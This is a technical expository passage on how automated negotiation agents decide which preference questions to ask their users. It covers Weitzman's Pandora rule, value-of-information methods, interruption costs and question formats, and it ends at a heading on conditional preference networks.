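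A high aspiration level favours ambitious bids. Suppose the bakery's agent knows the value of two bids, one worth 0.9 with a 20% chance of acceptance and one worth 0.65 with an 80% chance. With an aspiration level of 0.8, sending the first bid is worth 0.82 and sending the second is worth 0.68. Once the level has dropped to the bakery's reservation value of 0.4, sending the first is worth 0.50 and sending the second is worth 0.60, so the agent should send the safer bid.

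The same formula covers accepting and walking away. A bid that the opponent has already proposed has p = 1, so its value is U. Ending the talks counts as one more bid, whose known value is the reservation value. The agent picks whichever option has the highest value.

### Pandora's problem

Before choosing a bid to send, the agent can ask the user about bids whose value it does not yet know. An answer helps if it reveals a bid that is worth more to send than the best one known so far. If it doesn't, the agent can ask about another bid, so the value of one question depends on the questions that might follow it. Calculating this value by brute force means considering every set of bids still to ask about. There are 1,024 such sets with ten bids, and each further bid doubles the number.

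Weitzman (1979) had already solved a problem with the same structure in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*. Pandora has several closed boxes. Each costs something to open and contains a reward drawn independently from a known distribution. She may open as many as she likes, in any order, but can keep only one reward. In the negotiation, an unknown bid is a closed box, the bother cost is the cost of opening it, and the reward is v, the value of sending the bid.

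The solution gives each box an index z, defined by

E[max(v − z, 0)] = c

A bid's index, z, is the value at which the expected excess of the bid's worth over z equals the cost of asking the user about it. If the agent already had something worth exactly z, asking about the bid would leave it no better or worse off on average. The agent asks about the bid with the highest index first and continues in descending order until the best known bid is worth more than every remaining index.

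The user's answer about a bid matters only if the opponent then accepts the bid, so a bid with a 50% chance of acceptance has the same index as one that is certain to be accepted but costs twice as much to ask about.

Each bid's index depends only on that bid, not on the other bids or on earlier answers. The agent can therefore calculate each index once per round, sort the list and work down it. Sorting takes the most computation, so the number of steps for n bids is proportional to n log n.

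Surprisingly, such a short-sighted number gives the best possible plan. Weitzman proved this by a long induction on the number of closed boxes. *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (Beyhaghi and Kleinberg, 2019) recounts a later, easier argument by Kleinberg, Waggoner and Weyl. It can be pictured with a sponsor who pays for every question. In return, if the agent chooses a bid it has asked about, the sponsor keeps whatever that bid is worth above its index. By the definition of the index, the sponsor at best breaks even, and loses money if the agent finds a bid worth more than its index and then chooses another. The agent therefore does at least as well with a sponsor as without one. But with a sponsor, questions are free and no bid is worth more to the agent than its index, so the agent cannot expect more than the average of the highest capped value. Pandora's rule reaches that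 limit because it always stops at a bid worth more than its index.

### Alice's three options

Baarslag and Gerding apply the rule to Alice, whose agent holds a risky software offer and a safe one. The agent could also make a counter-offer worth between 0.8 and 0.9, which the supplier would accept with probability 0.5. Having no software is worth 0.2, and each question the agent asks Alice lowers her utility by 0.2. The aspiration level is also 0.2 because the talks are nearly over. Each uncertain utility is uniformly distributed over its range.

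| Bid | Utility | Chance of acceptance | Value of sending it | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky offer | 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.37 |
| Counter-offer | 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.50 to 0.55 | 0.325 |
| Safe offer | 0.4 to 0.6 | 1 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.30 |

For the risky offer, the expected excess over z is (1 − z)²/2, which equals the cost of 0.2 when z is about 0.37. Each of the other two indices is below the lowest value its offer could have, so it equals the mean value minus the cost (0.525 − 0.2 and 0.5 − 0.2).

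The agent should first ask Alice about the risky offer and accept it if its utility is above 0.325. Otherwise, it should ask her about the counter-offer and then send it. It never asks about or accepts the safe offer.

The agent should ask about the risky offer first, even though its mean is no higher than the safe offer's and it could be worthless. If Alice would answer only one question, asking about the counter-offer would be better, yielding 0.325 on average after the deduction for asking, compared with 0.32 for the risky offer. But a bad answer about the risky offer does little harm when the agent can ask about the counter-offer next, and a good answer ends the search. The index reflects this because it does not depend on how bad the outcomes below z are.

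Weitzman's own example works the same way. A company can develop either or both of two processes that would lower its production costs, but it will use only one. Alpha would save 100 or 55 with equal probability, while omega would save 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. Alpha is cheaper and quicker to develop, and developing it alone is worth 55.5, compared with 19.7 for omega. The company should still start with omega, because it can develop alpha if omega fails. The whole plan is worth 56.3 if the company starts with omega and 55.9 if it starts with alpha.

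### Does the agent have to ask first?

In the plan for Alice, when the agent asks her about the counter-offer, it will send the counter-offer whatever she answers. The question costs 0.2, and the agent asks it only because it isn't allowed to send a bid whose utility it doesn't know.

The restriction is meant to guarantee the reservation value. It is unnecessary here because the counter-offer is worth at least 0.8 and the reservation value is only 0.2. Sending the counter-offer without asking has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.525, while the optimal asking plan yields about 0.35. The paper does not make this comparison, but both figures follow from its numbers. Even accepting the safe offer without asking would yield 0.5.

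No question is worth asking here once the agent is free to send bids without consulting the user. Even if the agent knew all three utilities exactly, its expected result would be below 0.68, a gain of less than 0.16. The most useful single question is about the risky offer, and it would be worth asking only if doing so lowered the result by less than about 0.11.

The restriction doesn't even protect Alice from a bad result once we count the bother costs. If the risky offer disappoints and the supplier then refuses the counter-offer, she has no software and has answered two questions, which leaves her with 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2. She has about a 24% chance of ending up below 0.2 under the asking plan, and no chance of it if the agent sends the counter-offer without asking.

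A better rule for this example would require a question only when a bid might be worth less than the reservation value, as the risky offer might. But dropping the requirement altogether makes the mathematics harder. Beyhaghi and Kleinberg study the version of Pandora's problem in which Pandora may take a box without opening it, which Laura Doval introduced in 2018. No simple ranking of the boxes is optimal in this version. In one of Doval's examples with three boxes, Pandora should open C first, then A or B depending on what she finds.

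The better of two simple strategies always achieves at least half of the best possible result. One follows Weitzman's rule, and the other opens nothing and takes the box with the highest mean, which is the best strategy in Alice's case. Beyhaghi and Kleinberg improve the guarantee to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, by choosing in advance which boxes never to open. At most one such box is needed, so a negotiating agent could consider each bid in turn as the one it might send without asking the user, treat that bid's mean value as its fallback and apply Weitzman's rule to the rest. With ten bids it would compare eleven plans, including the one with no unasked bid. *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2022) later showed that finding the exact optimum is computationally hard, and gave an approximation scheme that gets as close to the optimum as desired with more computation.

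### The 2015 experiment

Baarslag and Gerding tested their rule on 200 simulated scenarios with ten possible bids each, repeating every negotiation ten times. At the start, the agent knew only a uniform or beta distribution for each bid's utility, and the program drew the true utility from that distribution. The reservation value was 0.25, the deadline was 10 or 100 rounds, and the cost of a question ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05.

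The opponent had a fixed set of acceptable bids and proposed one of them at random on its turn. The agent knew each bid's probability of being in the set. The agent lowered that probability to 0 if the opponent refused the bid and raised it to 1 if the opponent proposed it.

Of the four rival agents, one asked about a random bid in every round and another asked about all ten bids. The third asked about the bids with the highest expected value after costs, and the fourth did the same but also asked about every offer it received. An agent with perfect knowledge of what the opponent would accept provided an upper bound.

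When questions carried no penalty, Pandora's rule did exactly as well as asking about everything. With a penalty between 0.1 and 0.7 per question, it obtained significantly more utility than all four rivals and came close to the upper bound. Asking about everything soon became a poor strategy, since ten questions at 0.1 each subtract the whole utility scale. The two agents that went by expected value came second. They ignored the chance to try another bid after a bad answer, and that chance makes risky bids worth asking about.

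When asking a question reduced utility by about 0.65, the best course under Pandora's rule was to ask nothing and end the talks, for a utility of 0.25. That result again depends on barring every agent in the comparison from sending bids of unknown utility. The average bid in these scenarios had a utility of 0.5 and an even chance of acceptance, so sending one as a last offer without asking the user about it would have been worth 0.375. The experiment shows that Pandora's rule is a good way to choose questions when the agent has to ask before it sends anything, but it can't show whether agents should have to ask first.

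The researchers also tried an aspiration level of zero and three schedules that fell from 0.5 to 0.25. With the optimal rule, the choice of schedule made little difference. The paper reports that the "Conceder" schedule did slightly better than "Linear" and "Boulware", but this order needs some caution because "Boulware" normally means holding out until late, and in the paper's formula the Boulware setting concedes fastest at the start.

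### Independent utilities and exact answers

The proof of optimality requires the utilities of different bids to be independent, so that an answer about one bid reveals nothing about the others. This conflicts with the additive utility functions that most of the field uses. An additive function for the van lease has only four unknown numbers, so four well-chosen answers would determine the utilities of all 18 bids. An agent that treated the bids as independent could still ask about a fifth bid.

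Weitzman expected the optimal strategy to become very complicated when rewards are correlated, and thought it plausible that a box should be opened earlier if its reward is closely related to many others. Baarslag and Gerding acknowledge that asking about the weights of the issues might be more effective when utilities are additive.

The model also assumes that each answer gives a bid's exact utility and is never wrong. Mohammad and Nakadai (2019), in *Optimal Value of Information Based Elicitation During Negotiation*, object that getting an exact figure takes time and many smaller questions, some of them unnecessary. If the first of these shows that a bid is worse than another, there is no need to find its exact utility. Alice's agent needed to know only whether the risky offer was worth more than 0.325, and Mohammad and Nakadai's own method uses questions of that kind. They do credit the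 2015 method for using an aspiration level, which takes little computation and makes the method practical under time pressure.

"Optimal" here also means optimal for a given aspiration level. The agent does not calculate what it would get by continuing to negotiate, allowing for the burden of later questions, so a poor schedule of aspiration levels can lead it to ask the user too often or too rarely.

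### What questions cost people

The rule requires a value for the bother cost. Baarslag and Gerding tried the whole range from 0 to 1 and left measuring it to human–computer interaction research, while the later competitions set a fixed value per query. The available studies measure the burden of interruptions in several ways, but not as a share of a negotiated deal's value.

In *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption* (2003), Microsoft researchers Horvitz and Apacible described software that estimates the cost of interrupting someone in dollars. It infers how busy the person is from computer activity, sound, video and the calendar, then computes the expected cost from what the person said they would pay to avoid each kind of disruption in each state. With five hours of recordings from each of two people, its models correctly identified the current cost as high, medium or low 73% and 64%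 of the time, compared with 53% and 37% for always guessing the most common level. When the researchers applied each person's model to the other, accuracy fell to 28% and 32%, so the cost of interrupting one user may be a poor guide to the cost of interrupting another.

A year later, in *BusyBody*, Horvitz, Koch and Apacible had four colleagues answer pop-ups at work for several weeks, clicking once to say whether they were busy. They found even these prompts somewhat annoying. One participant set the cost of an interruption at a dollar when busy and nothing when free.

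In the van lease, lowering the rent from €500 to €400 saves the owner €1,200 over a 12-month contract and adds 0.5 to their utility. At that rate, a bother cost of 0.2 corresponds to about €480 per question, while an interruption that costs a dollar, or roughly a euro, lowers utility by less than 0.001. Working out an exact utility is harder than dismissing a pop-up, but hardly hundreds of times harder. The bother costs at which Pandora's rule had its clearest advantage therefore seem realistic mainly for small deals.

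*An automated negotiation agent for permission management* (2017) reports a user study in which an agent negotiated apps' access to data such as photos and contacts and learned from the changes people made. The agent captured their preferences effectively but, to the researchers' surprise, did not reduce their engagement with the system.

Other studies measure effort or delay. In *Leveraging Characteristics of Task Structure to Predict the Cost of Interruption*, Iqbal and Bailey (2006) measured how long people took to resume what they were doing. In *The Effects of an Agent's Clarifying Questioning Behavior During Task-guidance and Collaboration*, Venkatakrishnan, Venkatakrishnan and colleagues (2026) had 54 people sort sets of 30 objects in virtual reality with the help of an agent that asked 6, 10 or 30 questions per set. Some participants got easy questions, such as whether an object had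 a star on it, and others had to count shapes or do arithmetic to answer.

Average mental demand, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 26 with 6 questions to 41 with 30, and from 21 with easy questions to 52 with hard ones. Participants could ignore the agent and consult a manual on the wall. Among those who ever did, the estimated probability of turning to the manual was 24% with easy questions and 59% with hard ones, a difference that was only just statistically significant. The effects of frequency and difficulty compounded, so frequent questions were fairly tolerable when they were easy, and results were worst when they were both frequent and hard.

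That is a problem for a model that adds up a separate penalty for each question. If the fifth hard question is more annoying than the first, the indices of the remaining bids should fall after every answer, and the proof of Pandora's rule no longer applies. However, the participants answered questions about objects in front of them, not about what they wanted.

Whether a question was worth asking also affects how tiring it is. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, had two annotators compare 120 pairs of conversations between language-model agents and simulated users. When one conversation had more questions than the other, the annotators judged it more tiring in only 62.5% of their answers, excluding ties. When the numbers were equal, they judged the conversation whose questions were less worthwhile to be more tiring 73.6% of the time. The length of the questions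 made little difference. This evidence suggests that Alice would find the question about the counter-offer especially irritating, because nothing depends on her answer. However, the annotators read transcripts and did not have to answer the questions themselves.

Zhang and colleagues also limited agents to one, two or three questions in customer-service tasks. Agents with these limits kept 86% to 94% of the total task reward, but only 49% to 80% of the gain from asking. A limit of three was better than no limit for users who would give up more than about two points of reward out of 100 to save one unit of attention. Each question takes one to three units, so the threshold is roughly 0.02 to 0.06 per question on a reward scale from 0 to 1.

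Language-model agents can also weigh the expected benefit of each question against the burden it puts on the user, much as Baarslag and Gerding's agent does. *Value of Information* (2026) reports that this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in four domains, including flight booking and medical diagnosis. When Zhang and colleagues adapted it to their own tasks, it did not reduce the burden on users, whereas a fixed limit did. The method is only as good as the agent's estimate of an answer's value, and Baarslag and Gerding's simulated agent had the correct probabilities from the start.

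Whether a question is worth asking can also depend on what else is waiting for the user's attention. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that share one person. Their model has separate penalties for notifying the person and for the time spent answering, and an agent can withdraw a question if it finds the answer elsewhere first. They prove that no ranking computed for each agent separately is optimal, because answering one question delays the others. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, a policy that took these delays into account reduced the total penalty by 18% to 31% on average compared with standard rules for when to ask. If the bakery owner had one agent negotiating for a van and another for flour, the decision to ask about the van would have to take into account the delay to the flour deal.

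## Which question should the agent ask?

Pandora's rule assumes that every answer reveals exactly what a bid is worth. In practice, the agent usually learns less. Suppose the bakery's agent asks whether a 12-month lease at €450 with insurance is worth more than 0.75 to the owner. A "no" rules out only the top quarter of the scale. The agent can then ask another question about the same bid or turn to a different one, so it has many small questions to choose from. To choose among them, it needs to estimate how much each answer is likely to improve the deal.

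In 2017 Baarslag and Kaisers found a way to calculate this value of information over a whole negotiation and built it into a program called the Optimal Query Agent. The agent has to work out the best way to conduct the rest of the negotiation given what it knows now, and again for each possible answer.

### Planning a sequence of bids

The agent's plan is a list of bids to send, one per round, until the opponent accepts one or the rounds run out. If αₖ is the chance that the opponent accepts the k-th bid and E[uₖ] is that bid's mean utility under the user model, the plan is worth

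V = α₁E[u₁] + (1 − α₁)α₂E[u₂] + (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)α₃E[u₃] + …

This is the expected expected utility of the whole plan, with a utility of zero if no deal is made. Searching for the best plan by brute force soon becomes impractical. With 36 possible bids and ten rounds, there are about 254 million sets of ten bids, and each set can be ordered in millions of ways.

Longer plans, like plans of two bids, should place bids with higher mean utility first, because swapping two neighbouring bids a and b changes the plan's value in proportion to αₐα_b(E[uₐ] − E[u_b]). The agent therefore only has to decide which bids to include. It starts with an empty plan, adds the bid that raises the value most, sorts the plan again and repeats until every round has a bid. For 36 bids and ten rounds, this requires evaluating 315 plans.

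This greedy method always finds the best combination, though greedy methods often don't. *Simultaneous Search* (Chade and Smith, 2006) proves this for a student who must apply to several colleges at once and will attend the best one that admits her. The negotiation has the same structure. In Baarslag and Kaisers' model, the agent learns nothing about the other bids from a refusal, so it loses nothing by fixing the whole plan in advance.

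One of Chade and Smith's examples shows why the agent can't simply take the best individual bids. In bargaining terms, the agent has two rounds and three possible bids, with utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0.48. The opponent accepts them with probabilities of 0.1, 0.9 and 1, so their expected utilities when sent alone are 0.1, 0.45 and 0.48. A plan with the two best individual bids has an expected utility of 0.498. The greedy method also picks the certain bid first, but then adds the long shot. Sending the long shot before the certain bid gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.48 = 0.532. The agent loses very little by trying the long shot when a certain bid follows it, while the bid with utility 0.5 adds little to a plan that already guarantees 0.48.

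The proof splits a sorted plan into an upper and a lower part. The plan's value is the value of the upper part, plus the value of the lower part times the chance that the opponent refuses every bid in the upper part. Putting a better bid at the top therefore shrinks the contributions of all the candidates below it by the same factor, and cannot change which of two candidates adds more. Chade and Smith use this to show, by induction on the size of the set, that the greedy set is the best set. Knowing that each extra bid adds less than the one before would not have been enough, since many problems with that property are computationally intractable.

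### What an answer is worth

Once the agent can find the best plan quickly, it can also price a question q:

VOI(q) = Σ Pr(r) · V*(r) − V*

V* is the value of the best plan now, V*(r) is the value of the best plan after answer r, and the sum runs over the possible answers. At each step, the agent asks the question whose VOI most exceeds the bother it causes the user. It stops when no question's VOI exceeds that bother.

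Baarslag and Kaisers illustrate this with a household whose agent trades electricity with a neighbour. The agent can offer part of the household's battery capacity now, a deal with a known utility uₓ. It can also offer to supply energy in 15 minutes, a deal whose utility could be anything from 0.5 to 1, with a mean of 0.75. The agent has time to propose both, and it can first ask the user whether the later deal is worth more than 0.75. Suppose uₓ is 0.7, and the neighbour would accept the battery deal with probability 0.8 and the later deal with probability 0.5.

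| What the agent knows | Mean utility of later deal | Plan starting with later deal | Plan starting with battery deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer yet | 0.75 | 0.655 | 0.635 |
| The user says yes | 0.875 | 0.7175 | 0.6475 |
| The user says no | 0.625 | 0.5925 | 0.6225 |

Without asking, the agent proposes the later deal first, for an expected utility of 0.655. A "yes" confirms that order. A "no" makes the agent start with the battery deal, which is 0.03 better than keeping to the old plan. Each answer has a probability of one half, so the question is worth 0.015. For any uₓ between 5/8 and 3/4, the general formula is

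VOI = (uₓ/2 − 5/16) · αₓ · α_y

where αₓ and α_y are the acceptance probabilities of the battery deal and the later deal.

The question is worth at most 1/16, and only when the neighbour is sure to accept either deal. The value is small partly because an agent that gets the order wrong can still propose the better deal in the next round. But fewer rounds don't always make the question more valuable. With one round left and the same probabilities, the battery deal is worth 0.56 and the later deal at most 0.44 even after a "yes", so the answer wouldn't change which deal the agent proposes.

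### Reducing uncertainty for its own sake

The agent could instead ask the question that reduces its uncertainty most, but the answer may not change what it does. Among yes-or-no questions, the one that reduces uncertainty most is the one whose two answers are closest to equally likely. In the energy example, asking whether the later deal is worth more than 0.75 splits the range exactly in half. But if the battery deal were worth 0.6 instead of 0.7, the question would have no value, even though it would halve the agent's uncertainty about the later deal, because the agent would start with the later deal after either answer.

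Baarslag and Kaisers tested both approaches in three small domains from the 2012 Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), an annual contest between negotiating programs. The agent had ten rounds. For any bid, it could ask the simulated user whether the bid was worth more than 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and the user always answered truthfully. The opponent made no offers and was more likely to accept bids that were better for it. The agent knew how likely the opponent was to accept each bid. All the agents planned their bids the same way, so any difference in their results came from the questions.

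At every bother cost tested, the Optimal Query Agent obtained more utility than the entropy-based agents, which asked a fixed number of questions to reduce uncertainty. It did significantly better than an agent that asked nothing as long as the bother cost per question was below 6% of the maximum utility. When the bother cost was zero, it nearly matched an agent that knew the user's preferences perfectly, and the small gap came from the coarse spacing of the cut-offs.

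The 6% figure depends on how little information the agents had at the start. They treated every utility value in the domain as equally likely for every bid, so all bids had the same expected utility. An agent that asked nothing could do no better than send the bids its opponent liked most, a poor strategy in a domain like Fifty-fifty, where one side's gain is the other's loss. An agent that began with a ranking of even a few bids would do better without asking, and would probably find fewer questions worth 6%.

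Entropy is also a weak guide to choosing questions outside bargaining. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, had a language-model assistant estimate how much the answer to a question would improve its response to an ambiguous request. Versions that aimed to reduce uncertainty instead were nearly as accurate, but with one of the models tested they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. When users could easily correct a response, the assistant often answered first and let them object. A negotiating agent can't do this as freely, because its user can't take back a bid once the opponent has accepted it.

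### Questions that cannot change the plan

The Optimal Query Agent has to find a new best plan for every possible answer to every question. Mohammad and Nakadai's FastVOI, published in 2018, avoids most of that work. It stores running totals of the plan's value and of the chance of reaching each bid. When an answer changes one bid's mean utility, the program moves that bid to its new place in the plan and calculates the new total from the stored ones. According to Mohammad and Nakadai, this yields the same utility as the original method, but the time per question grows logarithmically with the number of bids instead of linearly. For 1,001 bids, that means about ten steps instead of about a thousand, ignoring constant factors.

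The shortcut assumes that the plan contains every bid, sorted by mean utility, which is correct if there are at least as many rounds as bids. In a ten-round negotiation over 1,001 bids, the agent would have to choose which ten bids to send as well as their order. The versions of the Optimal Query Agent and FastVOI in NegMAS, a software library for automated negotiation, plan over all the bids regardless of how many rounds are left.

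In a 2019 lemma, Mohammad and Nakadai proved that a question is worth exactly zero if neither answer would move the bid to a different place in the plan, which rules out many questions at once. While a bid stays in its place, the plan's value is a linear function of that bid's mean utility. Before the user answers, the expected value of the new mean equals the old mean, so the possible gains and losses cancel. For example, with a battery deal worth 0.6, a "yes" raises the value of the household's plan from 0.615 to 0.6775 and a "no" lowers it to 0.5525, so the average is still 0.615.

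The lemma separates information that matters to the user from information that matters to the decision. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) give an example from production planning in *From Questions to Decisions*. A confectioner's records contain an outdated price for glucose syrup. Correcting it lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the most profitable blend stays the same, so an agent choosing the blend gains nothing by asking. The researchers also gave language-model agents 43 planning tasks in which a simulated operator knew facts missing from the records. Without an explicit calculation, the agents uncovered facts that affected the best plan only slightly more often (39% to 52%) than similar-sounding facts that did not (32% to 41%).

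### Choosing the cut-off

Mohammad and Nakadai's 2019 method also needs no list of questions written in advance. For each bid, it finds the most valuable cut-off to ask about. This is simplest when the agent considers every utility within some range equally likely, because an answer then only shortens the range. If a "yes" would move the bid to one given place in the plan and a "no" to another, the question's value is a quadratic function of the cut-off, with a single peak that the agent can find from a formula. The agent does this for every pair of places, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of bids.

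In the energy example with uₓ = 0.7, the best cut-off is 0.7, the utility of the battery deal. A question with that cut-off is worth 0.016 instead of 0.015. Knowing the exact utility of the later deal would also be worth 0.016, because the agent only needs to know which deal is better.

The researchers compared their method with FastVOI, Pandora's rule and random questions in ten ANAC domains with 11 to 1,001 possible bids, at bother costs from 0 to 0.1. Their method and FastVOI, which are both based on the value of information, obtained more utility than Pandora's rule and random questions, but the differences were not significant at bother costs below 0.01. Their method did slightly better than FastVOI at most bother costs, but the difference was significant only at bother costs below 0.035. An agent that knew the user's preferences did clearly better than all four.

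This small gain took a lot of computing. In a further test on randomly generated domains, the methods based on the value of information were generally more than a thousand times slower than Pandora's rule. Only FastVOI scaled well with the number of bids. An approximate version of the new method ran about twice as fast as the exact one with no detectable loss of utility. With only ten possible bids, every method except random questioning performed almost as well as perfect knowledge would allow, so the simplest of these would be enough.

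Like Pandora's rule, the method treats each bid's utility as independent of the other bids' utilities, although most of the ten domains have several issues to negotiate. Mohammad and Nakadai acknowledge this limitation and say that nearly all work on asking users during a negotiation shares it.

### Asking before the talks begin

*Querying User Preferences in Automated Negotiation*, by Magra, Baarslag and Spreij, uses the structure of an additive utility function. Its agent asks all its questions before the first offer, and each is about the relative importance of the issues. The user only has to name the best and worst possible bids, which get utilities of 1 and 0.

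For the van lease, the agent might first ask whether the owner prefers €400 for 24 months or €500 for six months, both without insurance. Each bid has the best value on one issue and the worst on the others, so the answer shows whether rent or length has the larger weight. If the owner chooses the low rent, the agent adds insurance to the €500 bid and asks again. An owner who still chooses the low rent gives rent more weight than length and insurance together, so the weight of rent must be over 0.5.

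The general rule is to add the next issue to whichever side has just lost. If all combinations of weights are equally likely at the start, each answer rules out exactly half of those that remain. After k answers, the fraction left is 2⁻ᵏ, where k can be at most one less than the number of issues. No other method can guarantee ruling out more, although one might do so by chance. Magra and colleagues compared the rule with random questions that avoided redundancy, for three to eight issues. The random questions ruled out more than the guaranteed share in 10% to 26% of cases.

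This guarantee can still leave wide ranges for the individual weights. With ten issues, nine questions leave 1/512 of the possible combinations of weights, but these combinations have nine dimensions, so halving the range in each dimension would reduce them by the same amount. In the van lease, the two answers leave the weight of rent between 0.5 and 1, and the weights of length and insurance between 0 and 0.5. The questions also use only the best and worst value of each issue, so the agent learns nothing about how the owner feels about values in between, such as €450 or 12 months.

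Like entropy, the rule is meant to reduce uncertainty wherever it lies. Before the talks, the agent may have little else to guide its choice of question, since it has no refusals or counter-offers to show which bids are realistic. Asking early also lets the user answer at leisure. Magra and colleagues did not test whether their questions led to better deals, and name that as the next step.

### Ratings, comparisons and rankings

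All these methods also depend on people being able to answer the questions. A person can't answer a yes-or-no question like "Is this bid worth more than 0.75 to you?" without knowing what 0.75 means. Mohammad and Nakadai point out that the question is equivalent to asking the person to compare the bid with a standard gamble that has a 75% chance of yielding the best bid.

An agent can ask which of two bids the user prefers, so the user doesn't have to put a number on either. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025) treats questions about a bid's value and questions comparing two bids as the two basic kinds available to a mediator. The Optimal Query Agent can use either kind, but 36 bids form 630 pairs, and considering every pair makes the calculation grow with the cube of the number of bids.

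A comparison is sometimes useful when no threshold question is. Suppose the agent thinks that one bid is worth between 0.2 and 0.7 and another between 0.45 and 0.95, with all values in each range equally likely. The means are 0.45 and 0.7. A single answer about one bid can't raise the lower mean above 0.7 or reduce the higher mean below 0.45, so every threshold question has no value by the zero-value lemma. But there is a one-in-eight chance that the user prefers the bid with the lower mean. Asking which bid is better is worth about 0.01 if the opponent is sure to accept either, and proportionally less otherwise.

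Comparisons would be enough even for planning if there were enough rounds to send every acceptable bid, because the best plan would be to send them in the user's order of preference. With fewer rounds, the agent has to leave some bids out, and the right choice depends on how much the user prefers one bid to another.

*Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) tests several kinds of questions that users can answer without giving numbers. In the pairwise version, the user compares the current favourite with one new option at a time. In the ranking version, the user inserts each new option into a growing ranked list. In the clustering version, the user picks the best option and sorts the rest into good and bad. A Gaussian process, like the one described earlier for negotiation, learns from the answers and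 selects the next option.

In simulations with five criteria, pairwise comparison led to worse choices than the other versions, especially when the simulated user's judgements were noisy. An option that loses a pairwise comparison drops out, so the program never learns how it compares with the other losers. But the researchers counted each answer as one step, even though placing an option in a long list takes more work than comparing two.

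They then gave 50 people one minute with each version to find a good job offer. Participants answered about 15 pairwise questions, or 8 to 10 of the other kinds, and found about equally good jobs with each version. This suggests that ranking's advantage in the simulation disappears once answering time is counted. Most participants still preferred ranking for a decision-making tool, although they found it slightly more effort and felt better understood by the pairwise version. Clustering was the least popular. The participants were following a description of somebody else's preferences, so the study did not test how well people can report their own.

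Two traffic experts from the city of Amsterdam used the system to make a real decision among 75 ways to control traffic signals. They answered 20 and 22 pairwise questions before they were satisfied, compared with 12 and 8 ranking questions. They reached the same choice with ranking but different choices with pairwise comparison. Both preferred ranking, though two people are too few to show that ranking gives more consistent results.

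Studies of other kinds of judgement give mixed evidence on ratings. In *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), 100 people judged computer-generated gestures. Choosing between two gestures was about six seconds faster per page than rating them, but people did not reliably prefer it. *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars* (2016) found that participants clearly preferred the ranking from their pairwise choices to those from star ratings or free numerical estimates. Pairwise choices took the longest in total because the researchers asked about every pair. Numerical estimates took the longest per question, so asking users for utilities directly may be slow.

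A negotiating agent can combine several kinds of question. It could ask the user for a short ranking before the talks, then ask them to compare pairs of bids when the order affects the plan, and save questions about gambles for decisions that depend on how much better one bid is than another. The calculation by Baarslag and Kaisers can use a different penalty for each question, so harder questions can have a higher one.

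### Looking one question ahead

Like Chajewska, Koller and Parr's program, the Optimal Query Agent and its successors look only one question ahead, so they can miss useful combinations of questions. In the example with overlapping ranges, an agent limited to threshold questions would ask none, although two of them together could show that the order should change.

Looking ahead can also reduce the value of a question. Tang and colleagues measured the worst-case loss that each missing fact could cause in a plan, both on its own and once the agent knew the others. In a task about planning shared rides, a 25-minute limit on each ride made no difference on its own, but could cause a loss of 14% once the other facts were known. An earlier return time for one vehicle could cause a loss of 35% on its own, but less than 1% once the agent knew the rest. An agent that considers one fact at a time would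 therefore ignore the ride limit and overestimate the importance of the return time.

Baarslag and Kaisers suggest that an agent can treat several questions as one package, but 36 bids and nine cut-offs give 324 questions and more than 100,000 ordered pairs of questions. They also argue that planning many questions ahead may be wasted effort when the opponent's next move could change what is worth asking. Their experiments support one-step look-ahead as a practical compromise, since the agent came close to perfect knowledge when questions carried no penalty. The experiments don't show how much one-step look-ahead loses when each question carries a large penalty, because they included no agent that looked further ahead.

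### Wrong answers and wrong forecasts

The simulated users in the negotiation experiments answered every question correctly. If the user in the energy example gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, the later deal after a "no" has a mean utility of 0.65 instead of 0.625, and the value of the question falls from 0.015 to 0.010. At an error rate of 30%, the question has no value. Above that, an agent that trusts the answers does worse than one that never asks.

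People can also leave things out. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator who knows the missing facts. When the agent submitted a wrong plan, 43% of the human replies omitted the fact needed to correct it. A language model playing the operator without special adjustment omitted it 7% of the time. An agent tuned on such a simulated user may rely on more help than a person will give. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, who also used simulated users, list tests with real users as an important next step.

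The value of a question also depends on the opponent model. In the energy example, it is proportional to the product of the two acceptance probabilities. If the agent believes that they are 0.8 and 0.5 but each is really half as large, the question is worth less than 0.004 instead of 0.015, and the agent will bother the user for too little benefit. Mohammad and Nakadai included a flawed opponent model in their tests. The opponent accepted only bids in the top quarter for itself, while the agent thought that it might accept others too. The methods based on the value of information still beat the alternatives, which suggests that they can tolerate some error in the model.

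However, asking the user questions can't make up for not knowing enough about the opponent. In the Gaussian-process experiment described earlier, the agent fell slightly short of the best possible result even when asking questions carried no penalty. Leahu and colleagues attribute the gap to what the agent did not know about the opponent.

The assumption that a refusal doesn't change the chances of other bids is probably the least realistic one. Suppose the leasing company has a 50% chance of accepting a bid with utility 1, and the same chance of accepting a nearly identical bid with utility 0.9. It has a 60% chance of accepting a quite different bid with utility 0.7. With two rounds left, an agent that treats the three as independent will send the two similar bids and calculate an expected utility of 0.725. If the company would accept both of them or neither, it will refuse the second whenever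 it has refused the first, so the plan's expected utility is only 0.5. Following the first bid with the different one would have given 0.71.

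## Can an agent bargain with preferences that have no numbers?

Every method described so far eventually assigns each bid a utility, even if the user supplies only a ranking or a few comparisons. Some users would find it easier to state a rule, such as wanting a longer contract if the van comes with insurance. A conditional preference network, or CP-net, is a collection of such rules without any numbers. It can represent the bakery owner who wants a long contract only if it comes with insurance, which no additive function can do.

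### From conditional statements to an order

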